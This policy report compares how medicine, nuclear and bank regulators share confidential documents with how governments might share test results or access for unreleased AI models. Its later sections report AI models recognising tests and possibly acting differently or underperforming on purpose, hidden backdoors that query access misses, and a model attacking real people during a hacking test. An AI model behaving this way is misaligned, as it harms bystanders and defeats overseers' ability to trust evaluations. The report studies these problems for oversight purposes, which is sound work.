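# Sharing documents about an AI model versus granting access to the model: what regulatory precedents offer governments that test unreleased AI

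## What is the difference between a document about a model and access to the model?

Governments can learn about an advanced AI model by reading documents about it, or by getting access to it and running it. Regulators of medicines, nuclear plants and banks have mostly worked from documents, and over several decades they have built rules for sharing confidential documents with one another across borders. Several governments now want to run AI models themselves, sometimes before the public knows a model exists, and the company that holds the model is often in another country.

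European law already treats documents and access separately. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to request information and documentation from providers of general-purpose AI models. It can also obtain access to the models for evaluation, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists as a separate power. Before those powers took effect, the EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that requests for information would become mandatory, as would access to models "where necessary", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

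### Dossiers, assessment reports and inspection reports

Medicines give the clearest examples. A company that wants to sell a new drug submits a dossier to the regulator. The dossier contains data and descriptions, including reports and summaries of the clinical studies and an account of how the company makes the drug. The regulator's assessors review it and write an assessment report, which is the regulator's own evaluation of the product.

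The company's dossier and the regulator's assessment report overlap. The European Medicines Agency's *Revamp pilot on pre-filling assessment report templates* describes assessors who complete several reports on one application and often copy text into them from the company's papers. The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, expects the company to fill in the factual parts of the report. In its template, *Clinical Assessment Report*, it tells companies to do this without promotional intent and to cite the part of the dossier that supplies each piece of information. A reader with both documents can therefore trace a statement back to the company's data, while a reader with only the report has to trust the regulator for that step.

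An assessment report also changes during the review. EMA's template for new medicines, *CHMP assessment report*, provides for a first assessment at day 82 of the standard timetable, a list of questions at day 120, a list of outstanding issues at day 180 and then a final version. EU law requires the agency to delete commercially confidential information and publish the report, whether or not the medicine was approved, as the patient-education body EUPATI explains in *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR)*.

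An inspection report records what a regulator's staff found when they visited a site, such as a factory or a laboratory. It is based on their own observations, unlike a dossier, which is based on what the company chose to measure and write down.

AI has rough counterparts to these documents. Developers can give testers non-public information that together would make something like a dossier. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this information under four headings: training data, deployment plans, the developer's own test results and safety measures. The nearest thing to an assessment report is a government's write-up of its own tests. In July 2026, British and American testers jointly produced one on the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment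 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

### The model, its weights and the kinds of access

The AI models discussed here consist mostly of a very large set of numbers, plus a much shorter program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers, which are called parameters. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines a model's weights as all the parameters that training on massive datasets produces, and calls them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer.

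With query access, also called black-box access, a tester sends inputs to the model and reads the outputs, while the developer keeps the weights. Paying customers get similar access, though a tester may see more, such as the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

Even query access gives a tester evidence that documents cannot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have it as a minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A tester can ask a model the same question as often as it likes, which an auditor cannot do with a firm's human recruiters. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, which now looks too strong. Charnock and colleagues cite the case of Apollo, an outside evaluator, which worried that the low rates of deception it measured in Anthropic's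 Claude Sonnet 4.5 might partly reflect the model's awareness that it was being tested.

With access to internals, a tester can also read some or all of the values that the model computes on the way to an answer, or retrain the model on new material. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls partial access of this sort grey-box and full access white-box, and argues that queries alone severely limit auditors. No number of queries can cover everything a user might type, so testers can miss a dangerous ability because they never found the right prompt. Retraining can reveal such an ability. The probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word can also reveal it, because they let a tester estimate how often the model would succeed without running it thousands of times.

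The same readings also create a risk for the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, an evaluator could use those probabilities to work out the model's size and parts of its architecture, and with full access to internals might reconstruct some of the weights. But access to internals does not require a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes "de facto white-box" access, in which testers run whatever analyses they like on the system without copying its parameters. Protected hardware, such as a secure enclave, is one possible way to arrange this.

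How much access testers have to a model is separate from whether its safeguards are reduced. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters that block some inputs and outputs. A tester who asks for help with a cyberattack and gets a refusal learns little about whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore sometimes supply a version with the refusals or filters weakened or removed. American government testers frequently receive such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

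Under Charnock and colleagues' classification, this still counts as black-box access because the tester sees only outputs. But a malicious evaluator could use this version to get help with a real cyberattack. The term "black-box" describes how far a tester can see into the model, so it is a poor guide to how much harm the access could do.

### The parties

The developer is the company that trained the model and controls the weights. The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based. A partner government is any other government that seeks test results or access. These roles depend on the model. The United States is the home government for OpenAI's models but was not the home government when it tested Kimi K3.

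Four public bodies recur in what follows:

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Cabinet Office, does research to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers, and its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, carries its new name.
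- The EU AI Office, which sits inside the European Commission and has more than 125 staff, enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models and supports national authorities, as the European Commission's *European AI Office* page describes.
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports the Commission and in September 2026 was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

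A home government is usually in an easier position than a partner government, because the developer is subject to its laws and its officials can visit. The home government also has its own interests. A partner government that receives a test result from CAISI is dealing with a body whose tasks, according to NIST, also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The EU has legal powers over any company that offers a general-purpose model on its market, wherever the company is based, but most other partner governments have to ask. Some may never need access to the model, because AI Security Institute staff also brief allied governments on emerging capabilities and risks.

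### Six things that can cross a border

A partner government can receive anything from a single sentence to the model itself. The table lists these options from least to most exposing.

| What crosses the border | What the recipient can do afterwards that it could not do before |
|---|---|
| A conclusion, such as "no serious cyber risk found" | Act on another body's judgement, without being able to check it |
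| A test report, with methods, scores and margins of error | Judge how sound the tests were, and plan its own |
| Test transcripts, with the full inputs and outputs | Score the answers again, spot refusals and mistakes, and reuse whatever the model wrote |
| Query access | Ask its own questions and have the model do work, for as long as the access lasts |
| Access to internals | Look for abilities that queries miss, retrain the model, learn parts of its design |
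| A copy of the weights | Run, change and copy the model without the developer, with no end date |

A conclusion can contain very little information. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, the evaluator METR tested an OpenAI model, and OpenAI attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. METR learned that there was no conflict, but not what the internal results were. Full transcripts would let a reader check whether a poor score came from a weak model or a badly built test, but they can also contain details about particular pathogens or ways around the developer's safeguards.

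The order in the table therefore holds only in general. For example, transcripts of a reduced-safeguard version answering questions about pathogens could do more harm than a month of queries to the version the public will get.

Access does not replace documents either. If a model fails to answer a dangerous question, it may lack the ability, or a line in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, may be preventing an answer. A tester who has read the system prompt has a better chance of telling which. Charnock and colleagues therefore pair access with information in their proposed levels: query access with minimal information, partial access to internals with substantial information, and full access with comprehensive information.

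### Describing the work and doing it

A document describes a product but cannot be used in its place. For example, a complete dossier on a cancer drug cannot treat a patient. It may well help a competitor make the drug, but the competitor still needs a factory, staff and time.

Query access gives a government the model's work itself. If a government tests whether a model can find flaws in widely used software, and the model succeeds, the government then has a list of those flaws. Testing the model is therefore also using it, and an outsider who saw only the queries would often struggle to tell which the government was doing. Unlike the sender of a document, the developer can cut off query access at any moment, but the government keeps the answers it has already collected.

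Anyone with a copy of the weights can keep using the model indefinitely. Like a dossier, the copy is a computer file that people can copy, send or steal. The developer cannot switch it off, see what its holder asks of it or be sure of getting every copy back. The weights can also reveal some of the methods behind the model, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

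The contrast is weaker when documents reveal know-how, meaning the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who write mainly about know-how, consider it harder to protect than weights. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, while know-how is spread across code, documentation, messages and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Know-how is also very valuable. Thanks to better methods, the computing power needed to bring a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A technical file that explained a developer's latest methods could save a rival years of work.

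The rival would still have to train a model, which takes huge numbers of chips for the largest models. Small specialist tools may be much easier to re-create from a description. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a test of whether leading coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can do so reliably, giving someone a paper about such a tool is almost the same as giving them the tool.

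### Why it matters that a model is unreleased

Much of the difficulty goes away when a model is already on the market. The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers didn't have to keep the model's existence secret, and anyone who doubted their report could soon run the model and check.

If a developer has not yet released a model to the public, even the information in the top row of the table is sensitive. A reader of a one-line finding that a certain company's next model exceeds a danger threshold for cyberattacks learns that the model exists, that it is far enough along to test and what it is good at. Competitors and investors would pay for that information, and a hostile intelligence service would want it too. It may have to stay secret for a long time, since the evaluations CAISI had completed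 by May 2026 included some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST.

Query access to such a model also gives its holder abilities that most of the world does not yet have. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web. A government with early query access to a model like that can fix its own systems first or look for weaknesses in someone else's. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and that is a long delay for a cybersecurity agency.

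A partner government could instead wait for the release and test the public version, but safeguards can hide what the model is able to do, and query limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. The public would also already have access to any dangerous ability the government found.

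## What makes the exchange of confidential documents work among regulators?

Regulators of medicines, nuclear reactors and banks regularly share confidential documents with their counterparts abroad. The rules differ by field, mainly on whether the company has to consent.

### Three documents on their way abroad

When the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reviewing an unapproved medicine, it can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for its assessment of the same medicine. Under the US regulation that FindLaw (2025) reproduces, the FDA can send the assessment, including the company's confidential commercial information, if the company agrees in writing or if the FDA decides that sharing would serve public health. The FDA generally withholds manufacturing secrets unless the company expressly authorizes their release. *Confidentiality Commitments; Responding to Unauthorized Disclosure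 of Non-Public Information* (2023), an FDA guide for staff, explains that the unit handling the request obtains any consent needed and makes the redactions. In a signed commitment on the FDA's website, EMA and the European Commission's health department promise to rely on the exceptions in EU transparency law if somebody requests the document, and to warn the FDA, where they can, if a court or parliament demands it. The FDA promises not to publish documents it receives from the EU side unless the owner authorizes it in writing or the EU side confirms that the information is no longer confidential.

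In the nuclear example, the vendor itself gives the document to both regulators. GE-Hitachi submitted a report, NEDC-33926P, to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), which reviewed it together, according to their *Joint Report on GEH BWRX-300 Steel-Plate Composite Containment Vessel and Reactor Building* (2025). The report covers building the containment vessel and reactor building of the company's small BWRX-300 reactor from steel-plate composite modules. Under NRC and CNSC's *Charter* (2022), the companies involved also propose the topics for joint review. GE-Hitachi marks its secret passages with a dotted underline and double square brackets, and it explains in an affidavit why they should stay secret. When it did this for slides about the same report, the NRC agreed to withhold the marked text from the public, have its consultants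 sign confidentiality agreements, and notify the company before any later disclosure, according to NRC's *Request for Withholding Information from Public Disclosure for GE-Hitachi Nuclear Energy Americas* (2024).

Banks have less say in whether regulators share documents about them. If the supervisor in a foreign bank's home country wants the Federal Reserve's examination report on the bank's New York branch, Fed staff decide whether to send it. The procedure, set out in the Fed's *Communications with Foreign Bank Regulatory and Supervisory Authorities* (2001), has no step for the bank's consent. Staff remove customer information unless the foreign supervisor specifically asks for it and the Fed agrees. A supervisor without a standing agreement must explain why it wants the report, use it only for supervision and keep it confidential as far as possible. The home supervisor may then share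 findings in a supervisory college, a permanent forum for the authorities that oversee one international bank, and it decides what each circle of members receives. Capital and liquidity plans, for example, may be suitable only for a small core group, according to the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory colleges* (2026).

Regulators' promises to keep each other's documents confidential have little legal force. The FDA and its European counterparts state that they do not intend their commitments to create rights or obligations under international or other law, and the American and Canadian nuclear regulators include a similar line in their charter. Each agency keeps its promise largely because it will want more documents later. The European signatories acknowledge that publishing FDA information "could seriously jeopardize" further cooperation, and the FDA can stop sharing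 at any time. The Basel Committee expects bank supervisors to check, before they sign a statement of cooperation, that the other country's law protects information equally well and that the other authority has a good record in practice. It also warns that a college of supervisors may share information less effectively as it gains members.

### The conditions behind the exchange

Trust alone would not be enough if the documents were more dangerous. The exchanges also depend on seven conditions, each of which is already weak in at least one field.

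One reason is that a document is finite, so someone can read all of it before sharing it and remove a customer's name or a step in a manufacturing process. GE-Hitachi's brackets can protect a single sentence and leave the next one public. Conversation is harder to control, but the Fed counts oral communications among the confidential information it may share, and EMA and the FDA have posted liaison officials in each other's offices since 2009. Redaction is also little help when the reader needs the secret itself. A European regulator reads an FDA report on a factory to learn how the factory works, so a 2017 arrangement lets the FDA send full inspection reports with trade secrets included, as EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* describes. A separate American law permits this for foreign agencies that the FDA has certified as able to protect such secrets.

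As with the dossier on a cancer drug, someone who reads GE-Hitachi's report can't make or use the product straight away. The report could still shorten a rival's work. The company argued in its affidavit that competitors could use its results to check their own methods, and that they would avoid spending the money it had spent.

This condition holds least well for manufacturing know-how. A rival drug maker that already has a plant and trained staff may lack only the details of the process. After the FDA and EMA agreed to share full inspection reports, the lawyer Ha Kung Wong said in the Center for Biosimilars' *Inspection reports and proprietary information* that there was some concern in the industry about the manufacturing information in those reports. Bank reports fail the condition for a different reason. A trader who learns that a bank is short of cash can sell its shares within seconds,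 without having to copy a product. The Basel Committee therefore singles out market-sensitive information as something supervisors may be unable to share.

Patents and data exclusivity limit what a rival can do with a leaked document. A patent lets a drug company stop others from selling its molecule even when everyone knows the formula. Under data exclusivity, the regulator won't let a maker of copies rely on the original company's clinical trial results to get approval for a period of years. Neither helps much with a production technique that the company chose to keep secret instead of patenting, and neither protects a supervisor's opinion of a bank. GE-Hitachi's affidavit also covers inventions that the company may still want to patent, and in many countries a company can lose the right to a patent if the invention is published before it files.

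If a document leaks, the harm is mostly commercial. GE-Hitachi based its case for secrecy on its competitive position and the return on its investment. A government can weigh losses like these against the benefit of sharing, and compensation can make up for some of them. The FDA warns its staff that the owner of wrongly disclosed information may sue for damages.

Competitors are not the only worry when regulators exchange confidential documents. Two GE-Hitachi executives told the Canadian regulator that some papers in a reactor licence application might contain export-controlled information, meaning technology whose export a government restricts (Karkour and Sexstone (2024), in *GEH Correspondence in Support of the Ontario Power Generation Inc. (OPG) Request*). A leak of a supervisor's doubts about a bank could also start a run, which would hurt people who had no part in the exchange.

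Officials can mark and track copies of a document. The FDA tells the recipient that a document is confidential when sending it, and the Fed records what it sent and to whom. The FDA prohibits a foreign agency from passing a document even to another unit of its own government if that unit has not signed a confidentiality commitment, and treats doing so as an unauthorized disclosure. The foreign agency must report any unauthorized disclosure within a day of discovering it, and the FDA then asks for every copy to be returned or destroyed.

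That can work when the recipient is another agency, but not when it is the general public. In November 2024, the Canadian regulator mistakenly posted GE-Hitachi's proprietary report on its website for roughly three weeks. CNSC's *Notice* instructed anyone who had the protected files to stop using them, destroy them along with any notes or summaries, and pass the instruction on to everyone they had shared them with. The regulator had no practical way to check whether strangers complied. Even so, Canada licensed the construction of a BWRX-300 in March 2025, and the two regulators published their joint conclusions on the leaked report that December. This is one case, and how much the leak harmed GE-Hitachi is unknown, but it suggests that document exchange can survive a serious mistake.

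Another condition is that the first regulator has already done the testing or at least checked the company's own tests. The EU and the United States rely on this most for factory inspections. They accept each other's inspections for some types of medicines and can waive testing for batches entering their territory.

Reactor regulators rely on one another less. The NRC and the CNSC agreed that GE-Hitachi's method was an acceptable way to meet both countries' requirements, but the NRC attached limitations and conditions, the CNSC added comments, and the joint report binds neither of them. Canadian design standards didn't explicitly cover the proposed type of steel structure, so the CNSC had to judge it under a provision for alternative approaches. Sharing the review avoided some duplicate engineering work, but each country still had to make its own decision. Bank supervisors also keep their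 individual obligations when they divide up tasks, according to the Basel Committee.

The recipient may also need no further help from the company. EMA can read a finished FDA assessment without contacting the manufacturer. But in the reactor review, GE-Hitachi revised its report twice in response to a joint audit and written questions from the NRC. It had good reason to, because power companies in both countries planned to build its reactor. An NRC official told the American Nuclear Society that the scope of such reviews "really depends on what the vendor wants", and that a vendor may submit a paper on a concept just to hear the regulators' questions (American Nuclear Society's *In an international industry, regulators cross the border too*). A company that wanted nothing from the foreign regulator might be much less willing to keep answering its questions.

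### Reading a document without taking possession of it

Nuclear regulators can also read a vendor's documents without receiving copies. During an audit, NRC staff often use an electronic reading room, a password-protected website where the vendor posts documents. The site normally prevents staff from printing, saving or downloading anything, and the vendor can close it when the audit is over.

Possession matters because of freedom-of-information law. According to the NRC's *Availability of records*, the agency will make records available to anyone who asks, subject to exemptions. The rules, as published on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, define an agency record as one "in the possession and control of the NRC". If a document stays on the vendor's server and the staff keep no copy, the NRC can argue strongly that it isn't an agency record and that nobody can request it.

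Documents that an agency takes into its possession don't automatically become public, since US law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. But the company then depends on the agency to apply the exemption, and the agency can later reverse its decision. The NRC told GE-Hitachi that it might review its decision to withhold the slides if, for example, a freedom-of-information request covered them. In the EU, the exception for commercial interests does not apply when there is an overriding interest in disclosure. A company that keeps its documents on its own server avoids most of this uncertainty.

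A drawback of only viewing papers is that the regulator can't base a decision on them. In 2026, the NRC planned an audit of a Westinghouse system that measures conditions inside reactors. Its staff were to interview the engineers and look at test plans, software development records and an analysis of possible failures, most of which were outside the official file. The NRC's *Audit Plan for the Regulatory Audit of the Topical Report WCAP-19042-P/NP* required Westinghouse to submit for the file anything the staff relied on to judge the system safe. Such an audit helps the staff work out which papers to request.

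The FDA has a similar arrangement for foreign scientists who visit the agency for a joint review. They can read confidential papers there, including manufacturing secrets if the review requires it. They must sign a confidentiality commitment and state in writing that they have no disqualifying financial interest in the industry. Because the FDA keeps physical control of the papers and visitors take no copies home, it can show them secrets that it could not ordinarily send to their own agencies without the company's express permission.

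Query access to an AI model looks much like a reading room, except that the tester leaves with text the model wrote. A government that stores this text possesses it, so under a definition like the NRC's, the text would probably be an agency record, even though the model never left the developer's servers. Its secrecy would then depend on exemptions again.

### How an unreleased model compares

A test report on an unreleased model meets most of these conditions. The government that wrote it can remove dangerous details and keep a list of recipients. But no patent or exclusivity period protects the news that a model exists and is good at hacking. The report also requires that a government has tested the model, which may not happen when no law requires approval before release.

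A developer cannot redact a model's answers in advance, because the model generates each one only after the tester submits a query. The developer can block certain topics, but if it blocks hacking, the tester cannot measure how well the model hacks. The tester can also use the answers immediately, including to train another model, a practice called distillation.

A copy of the weights is a finite file, but nobody can reliably remove a model's hacking skills from it the way an official can black out a paragraph. Weights meet one condition better than queries do, because the holder needs little further help from the developer.

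The table assumes a test report without full transcripts, and a model with at least one dangerous ability.

| Condition | Test report | Queries | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The content is finite, and someone can redact it | Yes | No: it depends on what the tester asks | No: the file is finite, but nobody can reliably cut out one ability |
| Reading it does not let the reader make or use the product at once | Yes | No: querying the model is using it | No: the holder can run and copy the model |
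| Patents or data exclusivity limit the damage of a leak | No | No | Hardly: the main protection is secrecy |
| The harm is mostly commercial | Mostly, if the report omits dangerous details | No | No |
| Someone can mark and trace copies | Yes | Partly: the developer can log queries but can't follow the answers | Hardly: a hidden mark might identify a copy but not show who is running it |
| The first regulator has already done the testing | Only if a government has tested the model | No: the recipient wants to run its own tests | No: the recipient wants to run its own tests |
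| The recipient needs no further help from the company | Mostly | No: the developer has to keep the model running | Mostly, if the recipient has the chips and the staff |

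## Can a test report stand in for running the model?

If a home government has already tested an unreleased model, its test report is the easiest thing to send abroad. The report exposes little, because the home government can remove dangerous details first and the reader can't use it to run the model.

Reports also save developers' staff time. Charnock and colleagues count the staff time that outside testing takes as one of the two main difficulties with wider access, along with security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes and similar government bodies, has ten members, according to its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). If all ten tested a model in the weeks before its release, the developer would have to arrange access ten times, whereas one report could serve every member.

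Regulators already rely on each other's findings when they accept foreign factory inspections or Common Criteria security certificates for IT products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar practice for private auditors of AI companies. The public would get a summary or a redacted report, while company boards, executives and some regulators would get the full one.

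The case against relying on reports is that a test score depends heavily on how the testers worked, which version of the model they had and how long they had it. Someone who has only the report can't rerun the test or change it.

### How far results differ between teams

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, on the same tests and got different scores. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first result was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now NAAIMES, 2024). All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

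To find the cause, the teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They had extracted the final answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning, which the scores alone would not have shown. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

Another gap came from a deliberate difference in how the teams prompted the model. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the US team scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time on its instructions, while the others used basic ones. None of the three scores is wrong, but a partner government that received only the UK score wouldn't know that better instructions could add more than nine points.

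Both tests were easy for the strongest models of the time, and the teams had chosen them to study the process of joint testing. A later exercise on hacking found that such choices sometimes matter much less. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe how the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 hacking puzzles. The teams first agreed on common settings:

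- a temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, of 0.7;
- ten attempts at each task;
- a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes;
- the same basic programming tools.

The teams then changed one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. Because the teams split the variations among themselves, the exercise measured the effect of settings, not how much results differed between countries.

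A higher temperature lowered the score of one model. The report's statistical analysis identifies that model as Model E, but the closing summary names Model F. The detailed results support the analysis, so the summary is probably wrong. A partner government that received only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both models.

The transcripts also exposed faults in the tests, which a reader with only the scores would have mistaken for failures by the models. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as missing files or timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task referred to a file called encrypt.txt when it was actually called encrypt.py, and that mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The models could still have solved the faulty tasks by other routes, so it is hard to say how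 much the faults lowered the scores.

None of these exercises appears to have used an unreleased model. The second, which tested safeguards in ten languages, used Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, whose weights are public. The third included tests of fraud and data leaks on one open and one closed model. Seah and colleagues don't name the closed model, but nothing in their description suggests it was unreleased. The exercises therefore show that institutes can track down their disagreements when several of them can run the model, which is easier than when only one can.

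Members that could not run a model also had less say in the testing. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the tests, and Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya did not pick the models or decide how to measure safety. It also did not rerun the tests, and there is no record that it was entitled to. In the third exercise, France and Korea could each look into a question of their own because they could run a model. France ran one on its own computers to try a different way of scoring, while Korea tried other temperatures and models of different sizes.

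### Which version, and for how long

A test report describes the model as it was on the day of the test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. They want each audit finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. This matters especially for an unreleased model, since the developer may still be training it. Charnock and colleagues note that the version testers receive may differ too much from the one the public gets.

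The same weights can perform differently depending on how a company runs them. For example, a provider may store the weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in at once. NAAIMES therefore advises testers to record the model version, the provider, the test code and all the settings, and to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs. It considers summary scores insufficient on their own. A partner government could ask for all of these records, but they amount to much more than a report.

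Testers also need time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's rules, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside testers often get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, though they give the figure as one week elsewhere in the same paper. Either way, the testers had at most about a quarter of the code's 20 days.

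With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can run existing tests and try basic prompts, which tend to find only the obvious problems. A partner government that reads "no serious risk found" in a test report should therefore ask how many days the testers had.

### What testers can detect at each level of access

Charnock and colleagues describe outside testing by what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level below.

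| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | What they can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, at least 20 business days | Query it, including a reduced-safeguard version and versions from earlier in training; read its written reasoning; turn filters on and off | The system prompt, the hazardous topics in the training data, brief statements about its own test results, and how the safeguards work | Mostly obvious vulnerabilities, and abilities that ordinary prompting brings out |
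| AL2, at least 20 business days | Retrain it on their own data; change how it selects words; see the probability of each possible word | How it ran its own tests, and the detailed settings of the product | Abilities that lie hidden under the model's usual behaviour; success rates, with less statistical noise |
| AL3, more than 20 business days | Read and change all its internal values; retrain it towards any goal they choose; examine the filters directly | What is in the training data, and full reports and transcripts of its own tests | Behaviour that prompting misses entirely, including signs that the model is underperforming on purpose |

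AL1 might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and AL2 would suit a model much more capable than the last one. AL3 is for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues believe the levels match three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their interpretation, since the code doesn't spell out what each standard requires.

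More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. For example, testers who can see the model's word probabilities need fewer runs, which helps when time is short. But detecting some problems requires a particular kind of access. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a certain trigger. Testers who can only query the model would find a backdoor very hard to detect, even if they also had the entire training dataset.

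A partner government therefore needs to know at which level the home institute tested. If the institute tested at AL1 and found no dangerous ability, prompting did not bring one out, but the model could still have one that a few days of retraining would reveal.

It is less clear how often this happens. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* made the general case for deeper access in 2024. Charnock and colleagues cite later experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal values or retrained it, and found dangerous abilities or behaviour that prompting had missed. The strongest evidence comes from open models. As of January 2026, outside testers had not tested a closed model with full access, so there was no good estimate of how much more they would find in a leading commercial model.

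### When the model suspects a test

A score can mislead even when the testers did everything right, because the model may detect that it is being tested. UK AISI tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example when it has a chance to cheat or get around its monitors.

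Suppose a home institute reports that a model attempted no sabotage in 500 test runs. If the runs were independent and the model never suspected a test, the institute could be 95% confident that the true rate of sabotage was below about 0.6%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, only 20 runs would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and the same calculation would only put the true rate below about 14%. Even those 20 runs may not show this, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down, as NAAIMES points out.

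This calculation is the pessimistic one, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still behave as it would have anyway. Anthropic used a stricter measure in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. It looked at the model's internals for signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong (cheema, 2026). The British and American figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly. But testers who see only a model's outputs could not have measured the 43%, so it shows what access to internals can add.

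Readers still can't use Anthropic's figure to correct a score. As cheema complains, the company gave little or no estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, or in which direction. A model could behave better than usual in a test, or deliberately do worse in a test of dangerous abilities.

A partner government can put more weight on a report that a model misbehaved than on a report that it behaved well. In July 2026, during a hacking test at the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would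 harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation.

The partner government would still face this problem if it ran the model itself, because its own tests might also look like tests. But it could make them look more like ordinary work and see whether the model's behaviour changed. With transcripts that include the model's reasoning, it could at least count mentions of being tested. A score alone leaves out these remarks, which NAAIMES recommends that testers report alongside their results.

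### Sending the tests to the home institute

The partner government can take a middle course between reading a report and getting access to the model. It writes its own tests and sends them to the home institute, which runs them on the unreleased model and returns the full transcripts. The partner then scores the answers itself.

Institutes have already tried parts of this on other models. In the third joint exercise, Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools that the models needed. Singapore ran these with the other tasks and sent the results to the other members to judge. For the hacking tests, the British, European and Australian teams used a version of one puzzle set that CAISI had prepared. Common testing software, such as Inspect and Moonshot, makes it easier for one institute to run another's tests.

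The partner government chooses the questions, so it can test the model in its own language or on the kind of software its hospitals use. It can also spot refusals and faulty tasks, such as the one with the misnamed file. The developer doesn't have to deal with a new tester, because the home institute already has access.

A government that has the transcripts can also score the answers itself by its own standard, which is useful because scorers often disagree. In the fraud and data-leak tests, Seah and colleagues compared the verdicts of two AI models with those of human judges. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient. Human judges also differed over what counts as harm, for example whether an AI agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

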